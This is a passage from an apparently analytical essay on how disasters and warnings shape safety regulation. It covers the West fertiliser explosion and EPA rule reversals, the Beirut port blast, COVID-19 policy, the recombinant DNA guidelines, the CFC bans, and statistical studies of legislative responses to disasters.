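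The Chemical Safety Board made 19 recommendations in January 2016, the most important of which asked the EPA and OSHA to add ammonium nitrate to their lists of hazardous chemicals. Feedstuffs reported that the Agricultural Retailers Association objected that the EPA's rule is about releases into the air, while the fertiliser is a dry solid. The objection is weak because the rule also covers flammable substances whose main danger is fire and explosion. The EPA left ammonium nitrate out of its 2017 revision, and the board closed its recommendation to the agency, judging the response unacceptable (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, 2019). The board reopened the recommendation in March 2023 after the EPA called ammonium nitrate a "priority chemical" for a future review (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, 2023). The changes the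 EPA proposed in 2026 did not include ammonium nitrate.

Smaller reforms did follow. A 2015 Texas law required dealers to keep ammonium nitrate away from combustible materials and let fire marshals inspect their stores. The EPA published a fact sheet on what fertiliser dealers must report. Firefighters probably learned the most. When a fertiliser store burned in Athens, Texas, in May 2014, they stayed back and evacuated the neighbourhood, and nobody was hurt. But most of the stores did not move. In 2016, 83 percent of the 40 Texas sites holding ammonium nitrate were within a quarter of a mile of a home (Texas Tribune, 2016).

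### The risk-management rule after West

President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety in August 2013, less than four months after the explosion. Unions and environmental groups had petitioned the EPA the year before to make plants consider safer chemicals and processes, so they had a proposal ready. The resulting rule came out on 13 January 2017, a week before Obama left office. Each president since has reversed his predecessor's policy.

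| Rule | Main changes | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Added outside audits after accidents, studies of safer technology, deeper accident investigations and joint planning with firefighters | Obama, unions, environmental groups |
| December 2019 | Removed most of the new prevention requirements and some public disclosure | Industry groups and a group of states |
| March 2024 | Restored and extended much of the 2017 rule, with more protection for workers who report dangers | President Biden, unions, groups representing people near plants |
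| February 2026 (proposal) | Would drop or weaken much of the 2024 rule | President Trump, industry groups |

Opponents of the 2017 rule used a dispute over the cause of the fire at West. In May 2016 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced that the fire had been set deliberately, though nobody has been charged. The Chemical Safety Board could not determine the cause and considered faulty wiring, a golf cart's electrical system and arson all possible, according to Industrial Equipment News' *West Report OK'd, Stricter Ammonium Nitrate Standards Urged*. The EPA cited the arson finding when it delayed the rule in 2017. A federal appeals court struck down the delay in August 2018 and found this reason weak. Most of the dead were emergency responders, the court noted, and the rule would have helped responders prepare whatever the cause of the fire.

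The court's decision brought the rule into force only until the EPA could finish rewriting it. The agency's head signed the weaker version on 20 November 2019. A week later a chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, exploded and tens of thousands of people had to leave their homes, but the EPA still published the weaker version in December.

The 2024 rule met the same opposition. Several states and industry groups sued, and the EPA rejected an industry petition that December (Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*). After the change of president, the agency reversed its position and proposed changes that it estimates would save companies about $235 million to $242 million a year (EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026)). Nearly $170 million of that would come from no longer making some existing plants install safer technology. The Environmental Justice Health Alliance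 objects that workers would also lose the authority to stop dangerous work.

The EPA argues that no specific data show that the requirements it wants to drop have reduced or would reduce accidents. But companies have until May 2027 to comply with most of them, so there has been no chance to collect such data. Almost any rule that changed with each administration would have the same problem. The agency has a stronger argument when it complains of overlap with OSHA's rule, because Congress told the two agencies to coordinate.

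In August 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later that year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The 2024 rule remains law until a final rule replaces it. Congress also let a security programme expire in July 2023. The programme had required sites with large stocks of dangerous chemicals, including ammonium nitrate, to report to the Department of Homeland Security, but West Fertilizer had never done so.

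### Beirut, 2020

In November 2013 the cargo ship *Rhosus* stopped in Beirut while carrying 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate from Georgia to Mozambique. The authorities judged the ship unfit to sail, the owner abandoned it, and in 2014 the port moved the cargo into a warehouse. On 4 August 2020 a fire there set off the ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed more than 200 people, injured about 7,000 and wrecked whole districts of the city.

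Many officials had known about the cargo. Between 2014 and 2017, customs officers wrote to the courts at least six times asking for permission to export it or hand it over, and in July 2020 the security services warned the president and the prime minister. A nominally temporary committee had run the port since the 1990s, but customs, the army, the courts and several ministries also had some authority there, so each could treat the cargo as somebody else's responsibility.

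Lebanon's government resigned within a week of the 2020 Beirut port explosion, and a German company later removed more than fifty containers of other dangerous chemicals from the port. No comparable overhaul of the port's management followed. The criminal investigation stalled because politicians wanted for questioning filed court challenges against the judges leading it. A court removed the first judge from the case in 2021. When the second, Tarek Bitar, charged the chief public prosecutor in January 2023, the prosecutor charged him in return and freed all the remaining detainees. Bitar resumed work in early 2025, under a new president, but by the end of that year nobody had stood trial.

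Foreign governments could act on the disaster more easily because their officials would not be blamed for it. Within days, Indian customs began to clear about 700 tonnes of ammonium nitrate seized in 2015 and stored near Chennai. India then changed its rules so that ports could dispose of seized stocks faster.

### COVID-19

The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. It fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly because, as DeLeo and colleagues point out, it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and experts had expected something like it. They found that it drew a great deal of attention from Congress and the press but had not yet led to much learning. Their evidence ends in 2020, and governments have done more since then.

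The largest international reform is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would have to set aside 20 percent of their vaccines, drugs and tests for the WHO to distribute, donating at least half of that share. In return, they would get quick access to samples and genetic data from new pathogens. Countries left the details of this exchange to an annex, which they aimed to finish by May 2026. No country can ratify the agreement until the annex is adopted. The United States took no part in the final negotiations because President Trump had ordered it to leave the WHO in January 2025. It also rejected the 2024 amendments to the older International Health Regulations, which took effect in September 2025.

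In December 2022, the US Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. Legislators dropped a plan for an independent commission like the one that investigated the September 11 attacks. The next administration left the office largely unstaffed. In 2025, that administration also cancelled about $11 billion in health grants to states and others, though courts restored some of the grants. It cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines as well, the type that companies developed fastest in 2020.

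American policy on risky pathogen research has changed twice. The dispute is mainly about "gain-of-function" experiments, some of which make a virus more contagious or deadly in order to study it. As late as December 2023, AI Impacts wrote that the theory of a laboratory leak in Wuhan had led to "no significant policy changes". In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that would have required extra review of such experiments at institutions with federal funding. The day before it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to replace the policy within 120 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. A Senate committee has approved a bill to create an independent review board whose decisions would bind funding agencies, but by the end of 2025 neither chamber had passed it.

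The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 helps explain why the pandemic led to little lasting reform. American intelligence agencies disagree, and most have low confidence in their conclusions. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had withheld information. Stricter laboratory rules make sense either way, since a leak could start the next pandemic. In American politics, however, supporting such rules came to look like blaming a Wuhan laboratory for Covid-19, and Presidents Trump and Biden both acted through policies that a successor could undo. China legislated on both possible causes in 2020. It banned most trade in wild land animals for food and passed a biosecurity law that covers laboratories, though outsiders cannot easily tell how well it enforces either measure.

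### Real learning and "fantasy learning"

Investigations usually follow disasters, even when reform does not. Birkland argues in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* that few of the resulting reports contain much learning. Officials want to be seen to "do something", and people with an existing cause present it as the lesson of the disaster. He calls such reports "fantasy learning documents", citing the White House report on Hurricane Katrina. Real learning happens when a careful investigation finds what went wrong and the changes follow from its findings. His example is NASA, which began to inspect heat shields much more closely after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003.

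The investigation of the West explosion was genuine, but the agencies ignored its central recommendation. Birkland distinguishes this outcome from sham learning. The 2017 rule is harder to classify. Its joint planning with firefighters addressed a failure at West, but its studies of safer technology came from the 2012 petition and did not apply to ammonium nitrate.

A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated COVID-19 for two years and published a report of more than 500 pages in December 2024. Its Republican majority concluded that the virus had probably leaked from a laboratory, and the Democrats disagreed in a separate report. Britain came closer to learning from the pandemic. In July 2024 its public inquiry found that the country had prepared for the wrong disease, influenza, and recommended regular national exercises. The government held a large one in the autumn of 2025.

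### Testing the explanations

Disagreement about the cause hindered reform most after COVID-19, because the two theories of the pandemic's origin implied different precautions. At West, the dispute was only about what had started the fire, so it mainly gave an argument to people who already opposed the rule. Reform after Texas City was narrow even though nobody seriously disputed what had exploded.

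The lack of a ready-made proposal best explains Texas City, because in 1947 there was no federal chemical safety regime to extend, but it does not explain West, where the Chemical Safety Board had made its proposal eleven years earlier. Divided jurisdiction explains much about Beirut and West, since in both places several authorities knew of the fertiliser or could have regulated it, and none was required to act. But divided jurisdiction does not always prevent reform. After the midair collisions of the 1950s, Congress put civil and military airspace under one agency.

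Organised opposition best explains the reversals of the risk-management rule. The companies and states that petitioned in 2017 also had allies in court in 2024, whereas people who live near a fertiliser store rarely know they have an interest to defend. Coffee described the same imbalance in banking. In Beirut the opposition came from officials protecting themselves from prosecution, but it worked in much the same way.

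Fading public attention explains less than one might expect. The EPA issued its strongest rules four and eleven years after the fertilizer explosion in West, Texas, when few people outside the state were still thinking about it, and the timing of changes to the rules depended on elections. Many Americans resented the COVID-19 restrictions, and by the autumn of 2021, while the pandemic was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, more than half of the states had passed laws limiting health officials' emergency powers.

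## Rules written before any disaster, and what made them possible

In the 1970s, American biologists accepted strict limits on gene-splicing experiments that had not made anyone ill. In 1978, the United States banned most spray cans containing gases that, according to a then-recent theory, would damage the ozone layer. American reactor licensing is another example of rules written before a disaster, but such rules are unusual. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies from 1896 to 2000, describes many authorities that ignored early warnings and sometimes even "loud and late" ones. American politicians could not settle on lasting rules for risky pathogen research even after COVID-19 killed millions of people.

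### The scientists' pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. It would have been the first experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by splicing together DNA from different organisms. Some of Berg's colleagues worried that the bacterium might infect a laboratory worker and start an epidemic of an unknown disease, and Berg cancelled the experiment.

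The worry spread, and in 1973 biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. In a letter published in *Science* and *Nature* in July 1974, the academy's committee asked scientists to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous until they understood the risks better. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, to write safety guidelines. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) reports that scientists observed the pause, although no law required it.

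In February 1975 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, in California. After four days they agreed to continue the pause on the riskiest recombinant DNA experiments and to carry out the others under safety rules they outlined at the meeting. They were responding to risks that Talbot, an NIH official, still described as "hypothetical" several years later.

### The guidelines of 1976

An NIH committee spent most of 1975 turning the Asilomar outline into detailed rules. The agency's director, Donald Fredrickson, then insisted on a public hearing, which many scientists resented. The NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

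The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment, including any that released altered organisms into the environment or gave drug resistance to organisms that cause disease. They sorted all other experiments by possible danger and required two kinds of protection. The first was physical. The National Library of Medicine describes four levels of laboratory, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a specially built one whose workers wore protective equipment such as full-body suits. The second was biological. For the more dangerous experiments, scientists had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. The usual choice was K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

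The NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines applied to research that the NIH paid for. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, stresses that they were not regulations and that they mostly used the word "should". Other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded, and most companies chose to comply, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). But nobody could force a company to follow them in research it funded itself, so they fell short of a full safety regime.

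Congress tried and failed to close this gap. In the summer of 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, fought Harvard's plan for a gene-splicing laboratory and warned of "a disease that can't be cured". Over the next two years, members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills. The best known, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a commission much like the NRC, with power to license laboratories and fine violators. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, Kennedy stopped supporting his own, and none became law.

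### Relaxing the rules

Researchers could test the danger directly. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, and all the bacteria died within a few days. In two years of regular tests, researchers never found K-12 in the stools of 64 people who worked with it. The NIH also paid investigators to deliberately attempt the worst case by putting a virus's DNA into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations made the mice ill, and it did so less often than the virus alone would have.

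Most scientists found these results reassuring. A few critics replied that gene-splicing had created a new route of infection in the one harmful combination. Some strains of *E. coli* could also settle in the gut of a person taking antibiotics.

The NIH loosened the guidelines in a revision that took effect in January 1979, and again in 1980, 1981 and 1982. By spring 1982 they no longer listed any experiment as banned. The NIH considered abolishing the guidelines that year but kept them, and American universities still follow them. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers to report accidents such as needlesticks to the university's biosafety officer.

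Fredrickson admits that the first version needed revision within six months. Its drafters had consulted too few experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. The NIH had also included no procedure for changing the rules, so they hardly changed for two and a half years while it held hearings and defended itself in court. The 1979 version allowed for regular revision and eventual abolition. Provision for revision matters in any rule written before harm, because its drafters have to guess at the danger and will probably get some of it wrong.

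Some critics thought scientists had not agreed that the danger was small until Congress threatened to regulate them. The NIH also both funded and policed the research. Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest played some part, but point out that the Atomic Energy Commission had the same two roles and that scientists went on arguing about reactors for decades. They think the biologists agreed because they had experiments to settle the question.

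The guidelines may have prevented no harm. By the mid-1980s, scientists had done thousands of experiments without any known illness, including several years' work under looser rules, which suggests that the risk was small from the start. Fredrickson thought people might one day regard the affair as a "social aberration", but he still believed the scientists had been right to pause, because they could not have known the result beforehand.

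### From a theory to the aerosol ban

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy some of it. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans and refrigerators because they are not poisonous, do not burn and react with almost nothing. For the same reason, they last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, which can take ten years. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which react with ozone (O₃) in a cycle:

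Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

Scientists tested the steps of the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, because they could not simply measure whether ozone was disappearing. Its level varies by as much as 25 percent from day to day, and most thought a loss caused by CFCs would be undetectable until it reached about 5 percent. By late 1975 weather balloons had found CFCs in the upper atmosphere in the predicted amounts, with less of them at greater heights, as would be expected if sunlight were destroying them. In laboratories, ultraviolet light split CFC molecules and released chlorine. Balloons and high-flying aircraft also found hydrochloric acid, an expected by-product, in higher concentrations at higher altitudes.

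American sales of these products were worth more than $400 million a year, and the industry wanted proof before any regulation. The American Chemical Society complained that a restriction would be the first "based entirely on an unverified scientific prediction". In its 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress instead told the EPA to restrict CFCs in spray cans if they could "reasonably be anticipated" to endanger public health or welfare, a standard that a well-supported theory could meet. The EPA banned most of these uses in 1978.

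The ban was fairly easy because manufacturers had other ways to make a spray can and had already begun to switch. The EPA also considered banning CFCs in refrigerators but decided against it, partly because manufacturers said they had no affordable substitute. In 1980 it proposed a limit on total CFC production, received about two thousand formal complaints and never adopted the limit. By then only Sweden and Canada had joined the United States in banning CFC spray cans.

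The scientific case for the ban then seemed to weaken. In 1979 a National Research Council panel estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16.5 percent of the world's ozone. By 1983 the estimate had fallen to between 2 and 4 percent. Each change was justified, because scientists were adding newly discovered reactions to their models, but a government still waiting for certainty in 1983 would have found little reason to act.

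### Vienna, the ozone hole and Montreal

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan for ozone research in 1977, and in 1981 governments decided to draft a treaty, which became the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985. Kuthunur, in an article for the History Channel, says 28 countries signed it, including most CFC-producing countries. The signatories promised to cooperate on research but accepted no binding limits.

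Eight weeks later, on 16 May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over Antarctica had fallen to abnormally low levels. People soon called this the ozone hole. AI Impacts wrongly lists the Vienna Convention, which came before the report, among the results of the discovery.

In the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987, governments agreed to binding limits that required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. How much the agreement owed to the discovery of the ozone hole is debatable. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* says that the discovery "spurred on" the negotiators. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee that the protocol was preventive action against "speculative future dangers", not a response to harmful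 events.

The chronology supports Benedick, though as a negotiator he has some reason to stress his own foresight. Scientists had not yet established what was causing the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The hole probably still helped, because it revived public interest in the subject. Negotiators could use that interest quickly because, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes, the Vienna meeting had already given UNEP the power to start talks on binding limits. The aerosol ban and the Vienna Convention are therefore clear cases of action before any known harm, and the Montreal Protocol is a mixed one.

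Producers were not eager for the protocol. *The Montreal Protocol*, by the Centre for Public Impact, says that DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress in 1987 that ozone loss was not an imminent crisis. An opinion article in the Church Times, a weak source on this point, says that American companies dropped their opposition because they had developed less harmful substitutes and perhaps feared lawsuits. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can doubt the science and still accept a treaty if it expects to sell the replacement.

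In March 1989 ministers accepted that the world should phase out the listed chemicals completely. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman, a co-discoverer of the ozone hole, credits "good fortune rather than good judgement". His view is reasonable, because the 1983 models had shown no sign of a sudden loss of ozone over Antarctica.

### How regulators averted catastrophe, according to Morone and Woodhouse

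Morone and Woodhouse wanted to know why, after so many warnings, no civilian technology had caused a catastrophe in the United States. They compared toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They had assumed that regulators had botched the job, but found "a surprisingly intelligent process" built from five strategies:

1. Protect against the worst case, for example by containing an accident or banning the most dangerous uses.
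2. Err on the side of caution while the danger is uncertain.
3. Test the risks instead of waiting for an accident.
4. Learn from experience.
5. Set priorities, because nobody can study more than sixty thousand commercial chemicals at once.

Regulators should then tighten or relax the precautions as they learn more. Regulation of recombinant DNA came closest to this approach. It worked less well for nuclear power, because nobody can run enough full-scale meltdown tests to learn how such accidents develop. It is harder still to apply to the atmosphere, where errors cannot be contained or tested on a realistic scale.

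Morone and Woodhouse admit that the good record owed something to luck and that some harm might not have appeared yet. They looked only at the United States and left out military technology. They also found no good answer to how much safety is enough. In 1982 the NRC proposed that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' risk of accidental death. But accidents that kill residents would be so rare that a hundred reactors would have to run for centuries to show that they met the goal.

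The good record they describe also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. They were concerned with threats that might kill thousands of people a year, so the explosion at Texas City would not qualify. Even by that standard the record is doubtful. They accept estimates that workplace and consumer chemicals, together with air and water pollution, cause 4 to 10 percent of cancer deaths. About 460,000 Americans died of cancer in 1985, so the low estimate implies more than 18,000 deaths that year. Those deaths are easy to leave out of a list of catastrophes because they were spread across the country and mostly impossible to trace to a cause.

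They were also too pessimistic about ozone. Writing before the Montreal Protocol, they called the necessary international action "improbable".

### Which conditions help

The table lists seven conditions that might explain why rules sometimes come early. Each was present in at least one case where rules came early and at least one where they came late or never.

| Condition | Present, and rules came early | Present, but rules came late or never |
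|---|---|---|
| A specific mechanism of harm | CFCs in spray cans | Greenhouse gases |
| Fear carried over from a related technology | American reactors, modified crops in Europe | British reactors before 1957 |
| Few developers | American reactors, CFCs | Private spaceflight |
| State control | American reactors, NIH-funded research | Windscale, Tuskegee, the port of Beirut |
| Cheap substitutes | American spray cans | Spray cans in most of Europe |
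| An industry that wants rules | Air Commerce Act | Airlines before 1938, bankers after 1907 |
| A disaster abroad | American right-to-know act after Bhopal | American fertiliser storage after Oppau |

Of the conditions that made early rules possible, the evidence is strongest for cheap substitutes. Spray cans and refrigerators used the same kind of gas, and the theory that it damaged the ozone layer applied to both, but the EPA banned only its use in spray cans, where it was easy to replace. Most European governments could have banned spray cans just as easily and did not, so a substitute makes a rule cheaper to follow but doesn't give governments a reason to pass it.

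State control helps when the state pays for or licenses other people's work. The NIH, for example, could attach conditions to its grants. When the state runs the dangerous activity itself, it has to restrain its own officials, and governments did this badly at Windscale, Tuskegee and Beirut.

A small number of developers is easy to supervise, but Coffee's account of banking suggests that small groups are also good at lobbying. The spaceflight companies, for example, have kept their moratorium for more than twenty years. An industry's support is neither necessary for regulation nor enough to secure it. The aerosol ban was imposed despite opposition from CFC producers, while the airlines waited years for the regulator they wanted.

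Fear of one technology can spread to another even when the two have little in common. AI Impacts connects European opposition to genetically modified crops with the cloning of Dolly the sheep and with mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed. Opposition rose sharply in many countries between 1996 and 1999, and national bans led to a de facto moratorium across the European Union. But the first large shipments of modified soya reached Europe in 1996, so opposition might have grown anyway. In the United States, many opponents of gene-splicing had campaigned against nuclear power. Kennedy's bill borrowed from nuclear regulation, but Congress did not pass it.

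Disasters abroad helped to change American law on drugs and chemical plants, but the fertiliser explosion at Oppau had no such effect.

Whether somebody can act without a new standalone law may matter as much as these seven conditions. Fredrickson already had the authority to set rules for NIH grants, whereas every bill to regulate gene-splicing failed. Congress did legislate on spray cans, but in one provision of a much larger air pollution bill.

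Nobody can say how much each condition contributes, because there are so few cases and several conditions are often present together. But the greenhouse effect shows that knowing the mechanism achieves little without the other conditions. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by about 6°C. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council put the likely warming at 1.5 to 4.5°C and recommended more monitoring, not immediate action. Fossil fuels had no cheap substitute, almost everyone used them, and some countries expected to gain from a warmer climate.

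## How often disasters produce safety laws

Most safety regimes may well have followed disasters, since rules that come before any harm, such as the American ban on CFC spray cans, are unusual. But anyone who expects the next disaster to bring regulation is assuming the converse, that most disasters lead to safety regimes.

The share of safety regimes that followed a disaster can be much higher than the share of disasters that led to a regime. Suppose a country has 20 safety regimes, and 16 of them each followed a different disaster. Then 80 percent of its regimes followed a disaster. But if the country had 200 comparable disasters over the same period, only 8 percent of them led to a regime. A new regime would therefore be unlikely after any given disaster, even though most existing regimes followed one.

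Whether disasters make regimes more likely depends on how often regimes appear without a disaster, which neither percentage measures. Suppose the country has 20 dangerous industries and 100 years of records, or 2,000 industry-years, with disasters in 200 of them. If 16 regimes appeared in those 200 industry-years and 4 in the other 1,800, the yearly chance of a new regime in an industry was 8 percent with a disaster and about 0.2 percent without. A disaster would then make a new regime 36 times as likely, but most disasters would still not lead to one.

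It is hard to count how often disasters produce safety laws, because the result depends on which disasters are treated as comparable. Almost none of the steamboat boiler explosions between the acts of 1838 and 1852 led to a law, but the share is much higher if only explosions as deadly as the *Moselle*'s are counted.

Banner's history suggests that most of the major rules on securities trading followed crashes. Several statistical studies start from the disasters instead, and measure the votes, bills or governments' reports on their own progress that follow. None of these amounts to a safety regime, but the studies can show whether disasters influence politicians at all.

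### House votes after five disasters

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, tested whether disasters change how members of the US House of Representatives vote. He used 380 environmental votes from 1973 to 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, had picked as important. Fifteen of them came soon after one of five disasters and concerned the same danger. The disasters were Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State. In simplified form, his model was

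chance of a pro-environment vote = member's usual tendency + effect of the year + B × (1 if the vote followed a disaster, otherwise 0) + other factors

so B compares a member's votes on the disaster-linked questions with the same member's votes on other environmental questions that year. If disasters won members over, B should be positive. Kahn estimated it at −0.054, which means that members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side. They were also 2.1 points more likely not to vote at all, perhaps because opponents of regulation preferred not to vote against it while the public was watching.

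Kahn argues that the proposals changed more than the members did. Environmentalists in Congress saw an opportunity after a disaster and asked for more, which lost them moderate votes. Sponsors of disaster-linked measures voted for the environmental side 73 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for other sponsors. When Kahn controlled for the sponsor's voting record, the negative effect shrank. The explanation is plausible, but there were so few disaster-linked votes that the difference between sponsors is only borderline statistically significant.

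Some members of Congress did increase their support for regulation, and liberal Democrats from the Northeast who received little corporate money were the most likely to do so. Support also rose on the votes that followed Love Canal and Bhopal, compared with other environmental votes in the same years.

A lower average did not mean that Congress regulated less. The environmental side won eight of the fifteen votes, including a 212 to 211 vote to make companies publish their toxic emissions. The League also tended to leave out near-unanimous votes. For example, the fifteen do not include the House's 375 to 5 vote for the final oil-spill bill after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. In a UCLA press release, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress*, Kahn stresses that the disasters did not reduce regulation. Love Canal led to the largest expansion, the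 Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste. He suggests that regulation grows least when there are few polluters to regulate, or when the threat of fines or public disapproval can change how firms behave.

We cannot use the study to estimate how many disasters lead to laws, because Kahn chose five that had become national sensations and had all led to a vote on legislation. A larger disaster can lead to less legislation. The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 released almost twenty times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*, but Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini (2019), in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, note that it led to no significant environmental legislation.

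Their own study of hurricanes gives more support to the idea that disasters change politicians. They used federal disaster declarations from 1989 to 2014 to identify the House districts that hurricanes had hit, and counted how many of 868 bills to address climate change each member sponsored or co-sponsored. A hurricane's path is close to random, so the districts it missed make a good comparison. Members whose districts were hit supported more of these bills in the following year, and the change lasted.

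Those members lost votes at the next election because they supported the bills. The members who responded were mainly those with safe seats, long experience or strong environmental records. This resembles Kahn's result, in that the disaster had the most effect on politicians who already leaned towards regulation. Sponsoring a bill is also a much smaller step than passing one.

### Mass shootings and state gun laws

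Mass shootings usually kill far fewer people than the industrial disasters that led to famous laws, but they are frequent and their timing is close to random, so researchers can compare many of them across fifty state legislatures. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, studied more than 20,000 gun bills and 169 shootings between 1989 and 2014 that each killed at least four people besides the attacker. They compared each state before and after a shooting with states that had none.

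A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15 percent the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Mass shootings caused only about 0.13 percent of American gun deaths in the period studied. By a rough estimate, it would take about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting.

Contrary to the proverb, where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, or on laws of either kind under Democratic control. Republican legislators argued that more armed citizens would stop an attacker. For example, after a school shooting in 2018, Florida let teachers carry guns.

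The estimate for tighter laws is imprecise. Paid coders read a summary of each law without knowing the study's purpose, and the researchers used only the 37 percent of laws that two coders agreed were tightening or loosening. Shootings that killed ten or more people led to more tightening laws, under both parties, but this result is based on only eleven cases. The method also misses any national response, because it compares states with each other.

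Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, looked at individual legislators instead. They used votes on gun bills from 2011 to 2022 to place 14,585 state legislators on a scale from permissive to restrictive. The 90 who had a mass shooting in their district did not, on average, change position afterward. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an average shift of more than about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small compared with the spread of views among legislators.

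Some legislators did change their positions. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, which killed twenty children and six staff, both Republicans who represented the area in Connecticut's legislature supported a strict new gun law. But a Republican legislator in California told Chen and Kappelman that party leaders had threatened retaliation for speaking about gun control, a claim the researchers could not confirm.

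The two studies are consistent if a shooting puts guns on the agenda and the majority then passes what it already wanted. Anyone counting the laws that follow disasters therefore has to record whether each one tightens or loosens the rules. Guns are an extreme case because the American parties are so far apart on them. Car safety in 1966 was closer to the other extreme, since nobody in Congress voted against the act.

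### Natural disasters in 85 countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest test. Under a United Nations framework adopted in 2005, governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning, that reduce the damage from natural hazards. The researchers compared the change in each country's average score between 2007–11 and 2011–15 with the disasters it had in 2007–11. They measured those disasters against the country's own history, so a country that often floods needed an unusually bad few years to count as hard hit.

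Almost three-quarters of the 85 countries reported some improvement, but the hard-hit ones improved no more than the rest. This was true whether the researchers counted events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. The relationship between disaster impact and improvement was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Chile and Japan are both rich countries that had exceptional losses, but Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest rise of any country, while Japan's did not change.

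Japan's result also shows that the scores could miss a major new safety regime. The country replaced its nuclear regulator after the 2011 tsunami, but the scores covered general disaster planning. Governments graded themselves, and eight years is a short time for reform. The earlier scores came from the same years as the disasters, so a government that reformed quickly after a flood in 2008 might already have raised its score for 2009–11, which would hide part of the disaster's effect.

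In *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (Uppsala University, 2021), Nohrstedt says that neither a country's wealth nor the type of disaster explains which countries reform, and that researchers need to look at the politics that follow a disaster. A review of case studies, *Do natural hazard events and disasters trigger political and legislative change?* (Kirk, Ricart and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar result. It covered 99 articles on natural hazards that had damaged farming, forestry or fishing, mostly in rich countries, and found limited evidence of political or legal change. Where governments did act, they typically reviewed a policy or reorganised the bodies responsible.

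These are weaker tests of the proverb than they may seem, because laws can't prevent earthquakes and there is often no company to blame for a flood. An industrial disaster usually involves someone whose conduct a law could restrict. Governments could also restrict emissions, but Galanis et al. (2026) still treat it as an open question whether disasters speed up or slow down action on climate policy.

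### AI Impacts' warning signs

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists twelve "warning signs" from other technologies. For each, it describes the harm caused, the relevance to the danger that activists cared about, and the result. The cloning of Dolly the sheep was followed by reform even though nobody had died. The entry on the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory lists deaths but no significant reform.

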